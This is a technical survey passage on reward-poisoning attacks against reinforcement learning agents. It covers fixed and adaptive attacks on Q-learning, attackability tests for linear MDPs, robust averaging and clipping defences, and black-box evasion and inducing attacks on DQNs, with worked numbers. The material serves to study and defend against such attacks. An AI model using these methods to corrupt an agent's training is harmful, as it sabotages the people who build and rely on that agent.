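Between the two thresholds, the theorems do not determine the outcome, which depends on the game. Suppose the budget in this example is 0.05. In the long run, A pays at least 0.95 on average and B at most 0.85, so B's estimate can't stay above A's. But the attacker can first add 0.05 to every reward until the estimates reach about 10.5 and 10.3, then cut A's reward to 0.95. If the agent explores with ε = 0.1, it updates its preferred action 95% of the time, so A's estimate falls much faster than B's and soon meets it. With a small learning rate, the agent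 then switches back and forth between the actions until both estimates fall to about 9.6, where A's estimate again rises above B's. The attacker can repeat this cycle indefinitely.

The thresholds move further apart as the agent gives more weight to future rewards. With γ = 0.99, the safety threshold in the example drops to 0.001 and the attack threshold rises to 0.199, but a constant attack still needs just over 0.1. As a defence, Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen those gaps, but it only helps if the attacker's budget doesn't grow with the rewards.

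### What a fixed attack needs

The constant change in the example is a *fixed attack*, in which δ depends only on the transition, so the same transition always brings the same false reward. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, had already analysed such attacks on Q-learning agents that minimise costs instead of maximising rewards. They call these attacks stealthy because they consider consistent falsification hard to detect. The agent learns as if the false costs were real, so its estimates converge, and each set of false costs leads to exactly one Q-table.

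Huang and Zhu also give an exact test for whether a set of false costs imposes a target policy. Let V†(s) be the discounted cost of following the target policy forever from state s under the false costs c̃. The attack works if, in every state, taking any other action a once and then returning to the target policy costs more:

c̃(s, a) + γ E[V†(s′)] > V†(s)

An attacker who knows the game can search for the smallest changes that satisfy these inequalities. Zhang and colleagues note that this search gives the smallest budget for any fixed attack. In the two-action example, the inequality reduces to B having a higher reward than A, so the limit is 0.1.

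Huang and Zhu's main example is a reservoir with three water levels and a valve that the agent opens or shuts, with γ = 0.8. Opening the valve generates electricity, and the attacker wants the agent to keep it shut when the reservoir is full, so that the water overflows. The true Q-values of the two actions at the full level differ by 35.32. From this, they calculate that the attack must fail if no cost changes by more than 3.532. This bound matches Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for a particular target policy.

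Applying the exact test to the same numbers gives a limit of about 17.66, five times higher. The attacker does best by lowering the cost of shutting the valve at the full level and raising every other cost, each by that amount. Raising all costs equally would not change any choice, so only the relative change of 35.32 matters, and it is just enough to cancel the gap.

The attacker does not always need access to every state. Huang and Zhu show that false costs at the full level alone can make the agent shut the valve there and open it at both lower levels, whatever the true costs at those levels. If being full looks expensive enough, the agent drains the reservoir at the lower levels to avoid filling it. To keep the valve shut at the full level, the attacker only has to make opening it look even worse. This can take very large false costs, so a small limit on each change could rule the attack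 out.

### Why adaptive attacks are faster

An *adaptive attack* also uses the agent's current Q-table. Zhang and colleagues tested adaptive and non-adaptive attacks in a row of five squares with a goal at the right end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives 1. The attacker wants the agent to keep bumping into the wall on the leftmost square and to walk right from every other square.

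With a fixed attack, the attacker has to wait for the agent to reach that square. Once the agent has learned to walk right elsewhere, it gets there only through random moves to the left, which it makes 5% of the time when ε is 0.1. By Zhang and colleagues' recursion, each extra square multiplies the waiting time by about 19. The wait is roughly 8,000 steps in this row and would be about 150,000 with one more square. The attacker can't leave a permanent reward for walking left, because the agent would then learn to walk left.

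The adaptive attack uses temporary rewards to lead the agent to one target state at a time, beginning with the one furthest from the start. It changes each reward just enough to make a step towards that state look best. When the agent arrives, the attack makes the target action look best in the same way, then moves on to the next target state without undoing the target actions it has already taught. The order matters because an agent that has already learned to walk right on the second square would rarely reach the first.

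Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected cost of this attack is at most

k|S||A|H/(1 − ε) + |A|/(1 − ε) × (|A|/ε)^k × D

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, k is the number of target states and H is the longest possible episode. D is the expected time between the two states that are hardest to connect, when the agent heads for its destination but still explores. In grid worlds where H grows no faster than the number of states, the bound is polynomial in |S|, but only if k grows no faster than the logarithm of |S|. With two actions and ε = 0.1, each extra target state multiplies the second term by 20.

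The budget must also be large enough for the attacker to make every change in full, which depends on the learning rate α. In the two-action example, one update with a change of δ moves A's estimate from 10 to 10 + αδ. Pushing it below 9.8 in a single step takes a change of about −0.22 when α is 0.9, but −20 when α is 0.01. An attacker who starts late in training, when the learning rate is small, would need a much larger budget or many more steps.

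For the fixed attack, their upper bound is proportional to L⁵, where L is the number of steps the agent needs to try every action in every state. With ε-greedy exploration, L can grow exponentially with the number of states. An upper bound does not prove that fixed attacks are slow in every game. The evidence that they can be slow comes from the row of squares.

### Results in the chain world

On the leftmost square, walking to the goal is worth 0.385 and bumping into the wall once first is worth 0.247. This gap of 0.1385 gives the paper's safety threshold of 0.0069 and attack threshold of 0.132. Zhang and colleagues ran each attack 1,000 times for 100,000 steps:

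| Attack | Budget Δ | Average steps without the target policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from the attack-threshold construction | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Adaptive, designed by hand | 1 | 30.4 |
| Adaptive, improved by reinforcement learning | 1 | 13 |

The adaptive attacks in the table had five times the budget of the fixed ones, but that does not explain most of the difference, because even the best fixed attacks found improved only slightly with larger budgets. At a budget of 0.1, though, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones, since knowing the Q-table is of little use to an attacker who can't change rewards enough to exploit it.

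Zhang and colleagues also report that all the attacks worked at 0.1, and conclude that the attack threshold of 0.132 is higher than necessary. However, they judged success by a cost well below 100,000, which does not show that the cost of an endless run is finite. A fixed attack at 0.1 would eventually fail, because bumping into the wall would earn at most −0.1 + 0.1 = 0 per step, while walking to the goal would still be worth at least 0.04. The limit from the exact test is about 0.103, so they are still right that 0.132 is higher than necessary.

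In rows of 3 to 12 squares with a budget of 2, the cost of the best fixed attack grew roughly exponentially with length, while that of the adaptive attacks grew only linearly. This suggests the polynomial bound is also too pessimistic.

Zhang and colleagues produced the improved attack in the table by training TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, to choose the false rewards. TD3 worked well only when it started from the hand-designed attack. Without that start, it did not impose every target action in any of four tests on rows and a 10-by-10 grid, probably because it failed to find the rarely visited target states. When TD3 started from the hand-designed attack, it took about 500 steps on the harder of two grid targets, compared with about 1,000 for the hand-designed attack alone.

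### The CartPole test

Zhang and colleagues also attacked a DQN on CartPole, this time to minimize its return. They first trained the agent without interference until it kept the pole up for the full 200 steps. They then continued training under attack but froze every layer of the network except the last, because the attacker's own learning algorithm had to take the agent's changing weights as input.

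Subtracting 1.1 from every reward turns the usual reward of 1 per step into −0.1, so a DQN agent balancing a pole does better by dropping it early. The agent's return fell much faster under a TD3 attacker, which watches the learner, so this information can also help an attacker against a DQN.

However, an agent that trains only its last layer can reweight its existing features but can't learn new ones, much like a linear model. In an ordinary DQN, false rewards would also change the features, and a fully informed attacker would have to track all the weights and the replay memory. The test involved only one small game. The bound on Q-values does not apply in that game, because an update for one state changes the estimates for others. Most real attackers could not see the agent's internal state, and later attacks don't require that access.

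### When a limited total is enough

Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, extend part of the theory beyond tables. For temporal-difference learning, which estimates how well a given policy performs, they show that the error in the learned approximation is at most a constant times the size of the attack. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give a test for whether an attacker can impose a target policy in a *linear MDP*. In a linear MDP, a list of numbers called features describes each state and action, and the rewards and the chances of reaching each next state are weighted sums of the features.

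Their budget limits the total change instead of the size of each change. They call a game attackable if the attacker can make the agent follow the target policy in almost all episodes while the total change grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The constant change of 0.101 in the two-action example fails this condition because the attacker has to make it on every step. The attacker could keep the total smaller by leaving B's reward alone and cutting A's from 1 to below 0.8 whenever the agent tries A. Each change is larger, at more than 0.2, but the attacker makes them less often as the agent learns to avoid A.

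This plan can fail when actions share features. Suppose the only feature is 0.5 for the target action and 1 for its rival, and its true weight is 0.8. The true rewards are then 0.4 and 0.8. False low rewards for the rival reduce the agent's estimate of the weight, but every true reward for the target action moves the estimate back towards 0.8, which makes the rival look better again. The target action stays ranked first only if the estimated weight is negative, so the attacker would have to falsify the target action's reward every time as well.

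Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem. They look for false reward weights that give the target action the largest possible lead over every other action in the states the target policy visits. The weights must stay within a fixed size limit and leave the rewards for the target actions unchanged. The game is attackable if and only if the largest possible lead is positive. The attacker then changes rewards only when the agent deviates from the target policy. An agent deviates less and less often if its average shortfall against the best policy shrinks to zero. With a constant ε-greedy exploration rate, the shortfall does not shrink to zero, because the agent keeps trying other actions forever.

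If ε is zero or negative, the paper calls the game "intrinsically robust", but it proves only that one standard learning algorithm, LSVI-UCB, resists every attack that keeps the total change to the rewards small. The paper also presents Zhang and colleagues' attack threshold as a special case of its test. The two-action example suggests that the match is only approximate, since the threshold there is 0.19 but an attacker who leaves B's reward unchanged needs more than 0.2.

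The theorem does not cover neural networks in general. The last layer of a DQN is linear in the features below it, but those features change during training, and the game's transitions may not be linear in them. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore used a neural network to learn linear approximations of three control tasks. For each task, they collected 100 approximations that were attackable according to their test and 100 that were robust, then attacked a learner in each for up to 20,000 episodes.

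| Task | Attack succeeded where the test predicted success | Attack failed where the test predicted failure |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

An attack succeeded if the agent showed the attacker's chosen behaviour, such as making the simulated cheetah run backwards. The predictions were mostly right, but the attacker succeeded in 7% to 12% of the cases predicted to be robust. The same task could be classed as attackable or robust depending on which approximation the network learned, so each prediction applies to the approximation and not to the task itself. The paper claims in its conclusion that its predictions are accurate for the original environments, but acknowledges in its theory section that there may be no guarantee for those environments.

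The verdict also depends on how accurately the tester knows the features. In artificial linear games, moderate errors in the reward weights rarely changed the verdict unless ε was close to zero, but even small errors in the features often reversed it. This is a serious problem for a DQN, which learns its features from the data that the attacker corrupts.

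## Arbitrary corruption of a small share of rewards

When each reward can change only by a limited amount, a large gap between actions has some protection. That protection disappears if the attacker can set even a few rewards to any value. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) studies this case with a model from robust statistics, which estimates averages from data with outliers. With a small fixed probability ε (not the exploration rate of the same name), the attacker replaces the reward with any number. Otherwise, the agent receives the true reward.

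### Convergence to the values of another game

Suppose an action's true reward averages R(s, a) and the attacker's replacements average C(s, a). The agent then receives, on average,

R̃(s, a) = (1 − ε) R(s, a) + ε C(s, a)

An agent in a game whose true rewards averaged R̃ would see the same data. Q-learning would converge to the correct Q-values of that second game, so it converges to them under corruption too. The proof requires a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace and assumes that the agent updates the Q-value of every action in every state at each step, a simplification called *synchronous* learning.

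Maity and Mitra then construct a game in which these values can be arbitrarily far from the true ones. In the starting state, going left pays d and going right pays −d, and what follows is equally good on both sides. The attacker replaces a share ε of the rewards for going left with −C and the same share for going right with +C, where

C = ((2 − ε)d + κ)/ε

Going left now appears to give a reward of −d − κ, and going right d + κ. The attacker can choose any positive κ, so the error of 2d + κ has no upper limit. With d = 1 and ε = 1%, false rewards of magnitude 199 are enough to swap the two apparent rewards exactly.

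Once false rewards are large enough to reverse the agent's choice, increasing them further makes its value estimates worse but not its policy. The agent goes right instead of left and loses 2d in true reward, whether κ is 1 or a million.

The false rewards can be less extreme in the two-action game, where A gives a reward of 1, B gives 0.8 and both lead back to the same state. If the attacker replaces 1% of A's rewards with −20, A's average falls to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−20) = 0.79, and B looks better. At a share of 0.1%, the false rewards would have to be below −199. An attacker who can also raise B's rewards can use false rewards about half as large. Replacing 1% of A's rewards with −10 and 1% of B's with +10 gives averages of 0.89 for A and 0.892 for B.

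These averages describe the long run. With a constant learning rate, one false reward can be enough to reverse the ranking of two estimates, as in the corridor. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, a reward of −20 drops A's estimate from 10 to 7.9, below B's 9.8.

### What clipping buys and what it costs

If the learner clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1, as many DQNs do, a false reward of −20 counts as −1. The attacker's best plan is to make A's corrupted rewards −1 and B's +1, which gives averages of 1 − 2ε for A and 0.8 + 0.2ε for B. The choice reverses when

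1 − 2ε < 0.8 + 0.2ε, or ε > 0.2/2.2 ≈ 9.1%

The attacker therefore has to corrupt rewards for both actions, about nine times as many in total as in the first attack. Corrupting only A's rewards takes more than 10%, and corrupting only B's never works because no mixture of 0.8 and 1 exceeds 1.

Clipping does no harm in this game because both true rewards are inside the range. Elsewhere it can hide the difference between large and small rewards, as with the ghosts and pellets in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The effect is worse in the gridworld CliffWalking. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) describes a version in which each step gives a reward of −1, stepping off the cliff gives −100 and ends the episode, and the best route takes 13 steps. After clipping, the fall also gives −1, so the agent would do better to jump at once, for a clipped return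 of −1, than to walk to the goal for about −13.

A wider clipping range would preserve the cliff penalty but let the attacker distort rewards more. If the learner clips at ±c, the choice in the two-action game reverses once ε exceeds 0.2/(0.2 + 2c). This threshold is 9.1% for c = 1, about 1% for c = 10 and 0.1% for c = 100. A single clipping range for a whole game has to fit its largest true reward, so decisions that depend on small reward differences get the least protection.

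A learner could instead discard any reward outside the known range. Maity and Mitra point out that this can fail if true rewards have no upper limit. An action that gives a reward of 1,000 once in a thousand tries and 0 otherwise has an average reward of 1, but a learner that discards large rewards would estimate that average as 0.

### Robust averaging

Their defence compares each reward with earlier rewards for the same action in the same state. At each update, the learner does the following:

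1. It adds the new reward to the stored history for that state and action, and splits the history into two halves.
2. It sorts the first half and finds a low and a high cutoff. With a long history, about 8ε of the rewards lie beyond each cutoff.
3. It moves every reward in the second half that lies outside the cutoffs to the nearer cutoff, then takes the average.
4. If the average is still implausibly large, it reduces it to a threshold that tightens as data accumulate.
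5. It uses the result in place of the latest reward in the usual Q-learning update.

In the two-action game, both cutoffs for A are 1 despite the occasional −20, so the learner recovers the true reward exactly. If the true rewards are instead normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the robust average after a long history is about 0.98, compared with 0.79 for the ordinary average. The robust average is still slightly below 1 because the false rewards are included as mildly bad ones.

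The fourth step guards against rare, large errors in the robust average. Without it, a single such error could push the Q-values far from their correct values, and the proof requires them to stay bounded at all times.

Maity and Mitra prove their guarantee against a stronger attacker, who knows the game, sees all the data and chooses which steps to corrupt, up to a share ε of the steps so far. The share must be below 1/16, because at 8ε = 1/2 the two cutoffs meet. With high probability, after T steps the largest error in any Q-value is at most of the order of

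r̄/((1 − γ)^2.5 √T) + r̄√ε/(1 − γ)

apart from logarithmic factors and a small term for the starting estimates. Here r̄ is a bound on the size of the true rewards. The first term is the usual error from limited data, which roughly halves when the agent collects four times as much. The second comes from the attack. It does not depend on how large the false rewards are, but it also does not shrink as T grows.

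The bound is too loose to guarantee finding the better action in the two-action game. The 2025 paper puts the constant for this robust average at about 35. With ε = 1% and a standard deviation of 1, the guarantee allows an error of about 3.5 in each action's average reward, but the two averages differ by only 0.2. The method can do much better than the bound when the noise is well behaved, as the figure of 0.98 shows.

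### The error that more data cannot remove

The 2024 paper conjectured that no learner could avoid the √ε term, and Maity and Mitra proved it in 2025 by constructing two games that produce identical data but have different Q-values. The action that gives a reward of 1,000 once in a thousand tries illustrates the idea. In one game, these rewards are real and the attacker changes nothing. In the other, the action always gives 0, and an attacker with ε = 0.1% inserts the 1,000s. The action's true average reward is 1 in the first game and 0 in the second, but the agent sees the same rewards in both however long it plays, so any estimate of the average must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. If another action always gives 0.5, the agent cannot tell which action is better.

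The standard deviation σ of these payments is about 31.6, and σ√ε is 1, which equals the difference between the two averages. The general lower bound has the same form, a constant times σ√ε/(1 − γ). To halve this part of the error, the share of false rewards must fall by three quarters.

With no noise, σ is zero and the bound disappears. Maity and Mitra note that if an action in a given state always pays the same true reward, the learner can take the median of the rewards it has observed for that action in that state. As long as fewer than half of those rewards are false, the median eventually equals the true reward. In the noise-free two-action game, this method tolerates far more corruption than clipping does. But the median is the wrong estimate when true rewards are skewed, since it is zero for the action that rarely pays 1,000.

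A DQN cannot directly use any of these averages, because they require many rewards from the same state and the same screen may never appear twice. It would have to pool rewards from similar screens, but the false rewards may already have distorted the features it uses to measure similarity.

### Learning from one action at a time

An ordinary agent sees the result of only one action at each step, which is called *asynchronous* learning. The 2025 paper extends robust averaging to this setting and gives a version that needs no advance knowledge of how large or variable the true rewards are. The attack term in its upper bound is divided by λ, the share of steps on which the agent takes the least-visited action in the least-visited state. If λ is 0.001, the term is 1,000 times larger. The upper bound does not prove that rare actions are this vulnerable, and the lower bound has no 1/λ factor.

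*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, July 2026) closes this gap. Its learner collects a long batch of steps without changing its Q-table, then computes a robust average reward for every state and action and updates the whole table once. The updates are less noisy because each uses many observations, and the factor 1/λ disappears from the attack term.

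The same method handles false next states, which corrupt the term max Q(s′, a′) in the update. The learner's Q-values must lie in a known range, so it clips the next-state values to that range before averaging. False values in a share ε of cases can then shift the average by at most ε times the range's width.

| Method | What the attacker controls | Attack term, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, 2024 | False rewards and when they occur | √ε/(1 − γ) |
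| Asynchronous, 2025 | False rewards, at random times | √ε/(λ(1 − γ)) |
| Asynchronous with batches, 2026 | False rewards and next states, at random times | The larger of √ε/(1 − γ) for rewards and ε/(1 − γ)² for next states |

For 1% corruption and γ = 0.9, both expressions in the last row equal 1. For γ = 0.99, they equal 10 and 100, so false next states may be the greater danger to an agent that plans far ahead. This comparison is only rough because the constants are unknown.

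The result holds only if the corruption occurs at random times. When ε is 1%, random timing makes about 1% of the rewards false for even the rarest action. An attacker who could choose which steps to corrupt could falsify every reward for an action with λ = 0.001 by corrupting only 0.1% of all steps. The agent would then never see a true reward for that action, so no average could recover it.

The proof also assumes that the algorithm is given the corruption rates or upper limits on them, and that each step starts from an independently drawn state. For agents that move from one state to the next, the 2025 paper uses only widely spaced steps, which are nearly independent. False rewards can make an agent that follows its own estimates stop trying an underrated action. This cannot happen in either paper, because the data come from a fixed policy that keeps trying every action.

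Batches can also be very long. With 100 combinations of state and action, λ = 0.001, γ = 0.9 and 95% confidence, the theorem's conditions require about 800 million steps. The learner may need far fewer in practice, but it has to store every reward and next-state value in the current batch.

In simulations with 100 states and 40 actions, Maity and Mitra replaced up to 1% of rewards with −1,000,000 and the same share of next states with random ones. Over 100 runs, ordinary Q-learning had large errors, while the batch learner stayed close to the true Q-values. The test was mild because random next states are not the most harmful ones and the discount factor γ was only 0.5, which limits how far errors spread.

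The 2025 paper also tested FrozenLake, a grid with a reward only at the goal. The attacker replaced 10% to 30% of goal rewards with negative values as low as minus one billion. The robust learner again stayed closer to the best policy. But this version's cutoffs trim at least 12ε of the data from each end, which is impossible once the corruption rate ε exceeds about 4%. The test therefore could not have followed the published rule with the true corruption rate, so it supports robust averaging in general rather than the theorem.

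### Exploration and the frequency of attacks

In *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (2021), Majadas, García and Fernández study an attacker who can only flip a reward's sign but may do so much more often. They generated 50 grids of 20 by 20 squares with obstacles and goals. Each goal was 20 to 25 steps from the start and gave a reward of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and all other squares gave none. Moves went in the wrong direction 10% of the time, and an episode ended at a goal or after 500 steps.

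The agent used SARSA, which is similar to Q-learning but updates towards the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the best action. Whenever the agent reached a goal, the attacker flipped the reward with probability p. Majadas and colleagues varied p from 0 to 1 and tested fixed exploration rates from 0 to 1, with attacks starting at episode 1,000, after the agent had learned a route. They also tested an exploration rate that fell steadily from 1 to 0 over 5,000 episodes.

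With p = 0.3, every agent with a fixed exploration rate got much worse soon after the attack began. Those that explored little partly recovered, but agents using softmax did not recover. Softmax picks actions with probabilities that depend on how far apart the agent's estimates are. Above p = 0.4, all the fixed-rate agents failed. Agents whose exploration fell over time did almost as well as unattacked ones when p was below 0.3, even when the attack began in the first episode.

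The agents were less resistant than long-run average rewards would suggest because they had a constant learning rate of 0.125. Flipping a reward r with probability p changes its average to (1 − 2p)r, which keeps the goals in the same order and above zero until p reaches 0.5. But at p = 0.3, the estimate for stepping onto the best goal averages 0.4, and three flipped rewards in a row push it below zero. This happens about once in 50 visits. The agent then values the goal less than wandering without reward and starts to avoid it.

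Majadas and colleagues attribute the advantage of low exploration to the number of goals reached. An agent that mostly follows its learned route reaches a goal more often, and at p = 0.3 most of the rewards it collects there are still true. However, agents with exploration rates above 0.7 behaved almost randomly even without an attacker, so their poor scores under attack are partly due to their random actions. Testing the learned policies with exploration switched off would separate the effect of these actions from the effect of the attack on learning.

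The advantage may also depend on the absence of other rewards. An agent that avoids a goal in these grids has no other reward to pursue, and a wrong move can still take it to the goal. In the corridor with the chest, the side door always gives a reward of 0.5. An agent misled about the chest settles for the door, and low exploration makes it slower to discover its mistake.

Attacking at every opportunity required the fewest flips. The attacker needed more than 1,000 flips at p = 0.3 to ruin the agents that explored most, fewer than 400 at p = 0.7, and about half that number at p = 1. The first two figures are not directly comparable, because the second leaves out exploration rates above 0.6. The learning rule still explains why a higher p requires fewer flips. If the best goal's estimated value starts at 1, six flips in a row make it negative, whereas true rewards between flips partly restore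 it.

The way Majadas and colleagues count flipped rewards also favours constant attacks. They count a flip only when the agent reaches a goal, so a successful attack soon leaves few flips to count. If the attacker flipped rewards for both actions in the two-action game, there would be a reward to flip on every step, however badly the agent played. Any p above 0.5 reverses the choice there in the long run, so an attacker flipping 51% of rewards would make about half as many flips as one flipping all of them. Majadas and colleagues name CartPole among the tasks that reward only reaching a goal, but its usual version gives 1 point per step and would be closer to the two-action game.

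The ranking also depends on the size limit. An attacker who could set a reward to any number could replace the six flips with a single reward below −7. A learner that used the median of its past rewards would resist both attacks for longer. If it had already collected 200 true rewards for a step onto the goal, the attacker would need at least 200 false ones to change the median, whatever their size. The same learner would adjust just as slowly if the goal's true reward changed.

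## Reward corruption by an attacker who does not know the agent

Planning each false reward from the agent's Q-values is much harder when the agent uses a neural network instead of a table. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) describes an attacker who avoids this problem by using no information about the agent's internals.

As in the attacks on tabular Q-learning, the attacker sees each state and action and changes the reward. This attacker knows the number and range of the values that describe states and actions, but not how the game works, which learning algorithm the agent uses or what its weights are. The attacker's budget allows reward changes on at most C of the T training steps, with a limit of B per step and E in total per episode. The attack is untargeted.

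### A false task with a bad solution

Xu and colleagues do not look for the best possible sequence of changes, because the number of attack strategies grows exponentially with the length of training. Their attacker instead chooses a false reward R̂(s, a) for every state and action before training starts and keeps to it throughout. At each step, the change is the difference between the false reward and the true one:

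change = R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)

The attacker changes only the rewards, so the states, actions and transitions stay the same. The agent therefore learns in an ordinary MDP with fixed rewards and transitions, which the paper calls an adversarial MDP. Any good learning algorithm will find the best policy for this MDP, so the attacker only needs an adversarial MDP whose best policy performs badly in the true one.

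The fixed attacks on tabular Q-learning use the same idea, but in the tabular case the attacker can calculate the smallest false rewards that work. That calculation is not feasible for a deep network in a complicated game, so Xu and colleagues use simple rules instead.

The analysis assumes that the agent always finds the best policy of a fixed game and spends little time on actions that look poor. The second assumption keeps the number of changed rewards low, because the attacker has to intervene only when the agent takes an action whose false reward differs from its true one. If the two rewards are equal for every action of the false game's best policy, the attacker rarely has to change a reward once the agent has learned that policy.

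Flipping the sign of every reward turns the worst policy into the best one, but the attacker has to keep changing rewards for as long as training lasts. Xu and colleagues tested sign flipping on two simulated robots, with the attacker limited to corrupting rewards on 1% of steps. On the HalfCheetah robot, an agent using the TD3 algorithm scored 7,603 under flipped rewards, 7,694 under random corruption and 9,610 with no attack. In two of the four tests, flipping did less damage than random corruption.

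### Adding the same amount to every reward

In the simplest attack, random corruption, the attacker adds a fixed number Δ to the reward with probability p on each step, regardless of what the agent does. This adds pΔ per step on average, so a policy whose episodes last L steps gains pΔL per episode. If all policies have equally long episodes, or if the game never ends, they all gain the same amount and their ranking does not change. In the two-action game with γ = 0.9, adding 0.5 to every reward raises the Q-values from 10 and 9.8 to 15 and 14.8, and the agent still chooses A.

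Shifting every reward by the same amount can change the ranking of policies when some finish sooner than others. In the corridor with the chest, leaving on square 1 gives a reward of 0.5 after one step, while walking to the chest takes three steps and has a discounted value of 0.81. If the attacker subtracts 0.2 from every reward, leaving is worth 0.3 and walking to the chest is worth 0.81 − 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.268, so the agent leaves. Subtracting 2 from a random 10% of rewards has the same average effect. Adding 0.2 to every reward would instead increase the chest's advantage over leaving.

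For a bad policy to overtake a good one, the average change per step must satisfy

p|Δ| > (J_good − J_bad) / |L_good − L_bad|

where J is the clean return, and Δ must be positive if the bad policy has longer episodes and negative if it has shorter ones. This follows from a theorem in the paper, which ignores discounting.

In CartPole, the clean return is the number of steps the pole stays up, so the right-hand side is exactly 1. It is also 1 in MountainCar and Acrobot, where each step gives a reward of -1 and the attacker has to increase rewards to make slow policies look good. With the largest reward changes that Xu and colleagues allow in these games, the attacker would have to corrupt more than 20% of steps in CartPole, 25% in Acrobot and 40% in MountainCar.

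A test on Acrobot with no limit on the number of changes confirmed that the sign of the change matters. A DQN still learned the best policy when the attacker subtracted from the rewards, but when the attacker added to them, the learned policy got worse as Δ grew. In the main experiments, which limited the number of changes, even the more damaging sign had only a small effect.

### Penalising chosen actions

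The more effective attacks use a *reference policy* π†, which assigns one action to each state. It can be as simple as a neural network with random weights. In the *evasion attack*, the attacker subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the agent takes π†'s action. In the *inducing attack*, the attacker subtracts the penalty whenever the agent takes any other action. Xu and colleagues also tested a *promoting attack*, a variant of the inducing attack that adds a bonus for π†'s action instead of penalising the others.

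Suppose that in CartPole each change is 5 points, a good policy balances the pole for 500 steps, and a bad one drops it after 20. The good policy agrees with π† on half of its steps. The bad policy is π† itself in the inducing and promoting attacks, and a policy that never agrees with π† in the evasion attack. Without discounting, and ignoring the limit per episode, the agent would observe these returns:

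| Attack | Good policy | Bad policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 20 |
| Random, −5 on 4% of steps | 500 − 100 = 400 | 20 − 4 = 16 |
| Evasion | 500 − 250 × 5 = −750 | 20 |
| Inducing | 500 − 250 × 5 = −750 | 20 |
| Promoting | 500 + 250 × 5 = 1,750 | 20 + 20 × 5 = 120 |

The evasion and inducing attacks make dropping the pole look much better than balancing it. The promoting attack makes balancing look better, because a policy that balances the pole lasts long enough to collect 250 bonuses by accident, while one that drops it collects only 20. This matches the results of Xu and colleagues' CartPole experiment, in which the inducing attack led to very low scores and the promoting attack had no effect however large the bonus was.

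Bonuses can work in MountainCar because failed episodes last longer than successful ones, which leaves more steps on which to collect bonuses. A policy that never reaches the hilltop and collects a bonus of 2.5 on each of its 200 steps would appear to score −200 + 500 = 300. A good policy that reaches the top in 101 steps and collects the bonus on the third of them where it agrees with π† would appear to score about −17.

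The inducing attack does not prevent the agent from following π† on only some steps. A policy that balanced the pole while agreeing with π† on 90% of its steps would incur only 50 penalties and score 250, far more than π†. A penalty of 5 is therefore large enough to make π† the best policy only if no such policy exists. Xu and colleagues prove that π† becomes the best policy under the corrupted rewards when the penalty is sufficiently large.

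With only two actions, evading one policy is the same as inducing the opposite policy, since both attacks penalise the same action in every state. The attacks differ when there are more actions. Evasion leaves the agent two unpenalised actions in every state of MountainCar and Acrobot, which have three actions, and three in LunarLander, which has four. Inducing leaves only one in all three environments.

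The two attacks need different reference policies. The inducing attack needs a bad one, so random weights work well. The evasion attack works best when π† plays well, because good policies tend to behave alike. In MountainCar, for example, penalising what an expert would do also penalises most ways of climbing the hill. When Xu and colleagues compared equal penalties in MountainCar and Acrobot, evasion did more damage with an expert or mediocre reference policy than with a random one. But the attacker has to train an expert on the game itself, so this version of the attack requires knowledge of the environment.

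### Why few changes can be enough

In the corridor, an attacker who subtracts 0.2 only for stepping right leaves the reward for the side door at 0.5. Walking to the chest from square 1 again appears worth 0.268, so the agent immediately leaves through the side door and receives an unaltered reward. The attacker changes a reward only when exploration makes the agent step right on square 1, which happens in about one game in 20 if ε is 0.1. The uniform subtraction of 0.2 leads to the same behavior, but the attacker has to change the reward in every game.

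Xu and colleagues observed this decline in MountainCar. They set the penalty to 10, removed the limit on the number of changes and counted the penalised steps. The count fell during training for both evasion and inducing, and eventually approached zero.

The share of steps on which the attacker must change the reward cannot reach zero if the agent never stops exploring. If ε stays at 0.1 in a game with three actions, random choices alone trigger the evasion penalty on about 3.3% of steps and the inducing penalty on about 6.7%. An attacker who can change rewards on at most 4% of steps could therefore sustain the evasion attack but not the inducing attack.

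The attacker also tends to use up the budget early, because under Xu and colleagues' rule it applies every penalty in the recipe until the budget runs out. A MountainCar agent that moves at random chooses the same action as the reference policy on about a third of its steps. If it never learned to avoid the penalty, a budget of 4% of steps would run out after 12% of training. After that, the agent would correct its estimates for the penalised actions only when it tried them again.

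### Results on four control tasks

Xu and colleagues attacked two kinds of DQN on CartPole, LunarLander, MountainCar and Acrobot. A *dueling* DQN estimates the value of the state and the relative merit of each action separately, then adds them to get the Q-values. A *double dueling* DQN also uses one copy of the network to choose the best next action and another to estimate that action's value, which reduces overestimation. They repeated each experiment ten times and scored each agent by the best policy it found during training.

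| Game | Training steps | Largest change per step | Largest total change per episode | Unattacked dueling DQN | Unattacked double dueling DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 80,000 | 5 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| LunarLander | 120,000 | 4 | 800 | 202 | 154 |
| MountainCar | 80,000 | 2.5 | 200 | −101 | −108 |
| Acrobot | 80,000 | 4 | 500 | −100 | −101 |

The last two columns come from the attacker's own practice. Xu and colleagues obtained expert reference policies by training both kinds of DQN on the unaltered games for the same number of steps and keeping the best policy.

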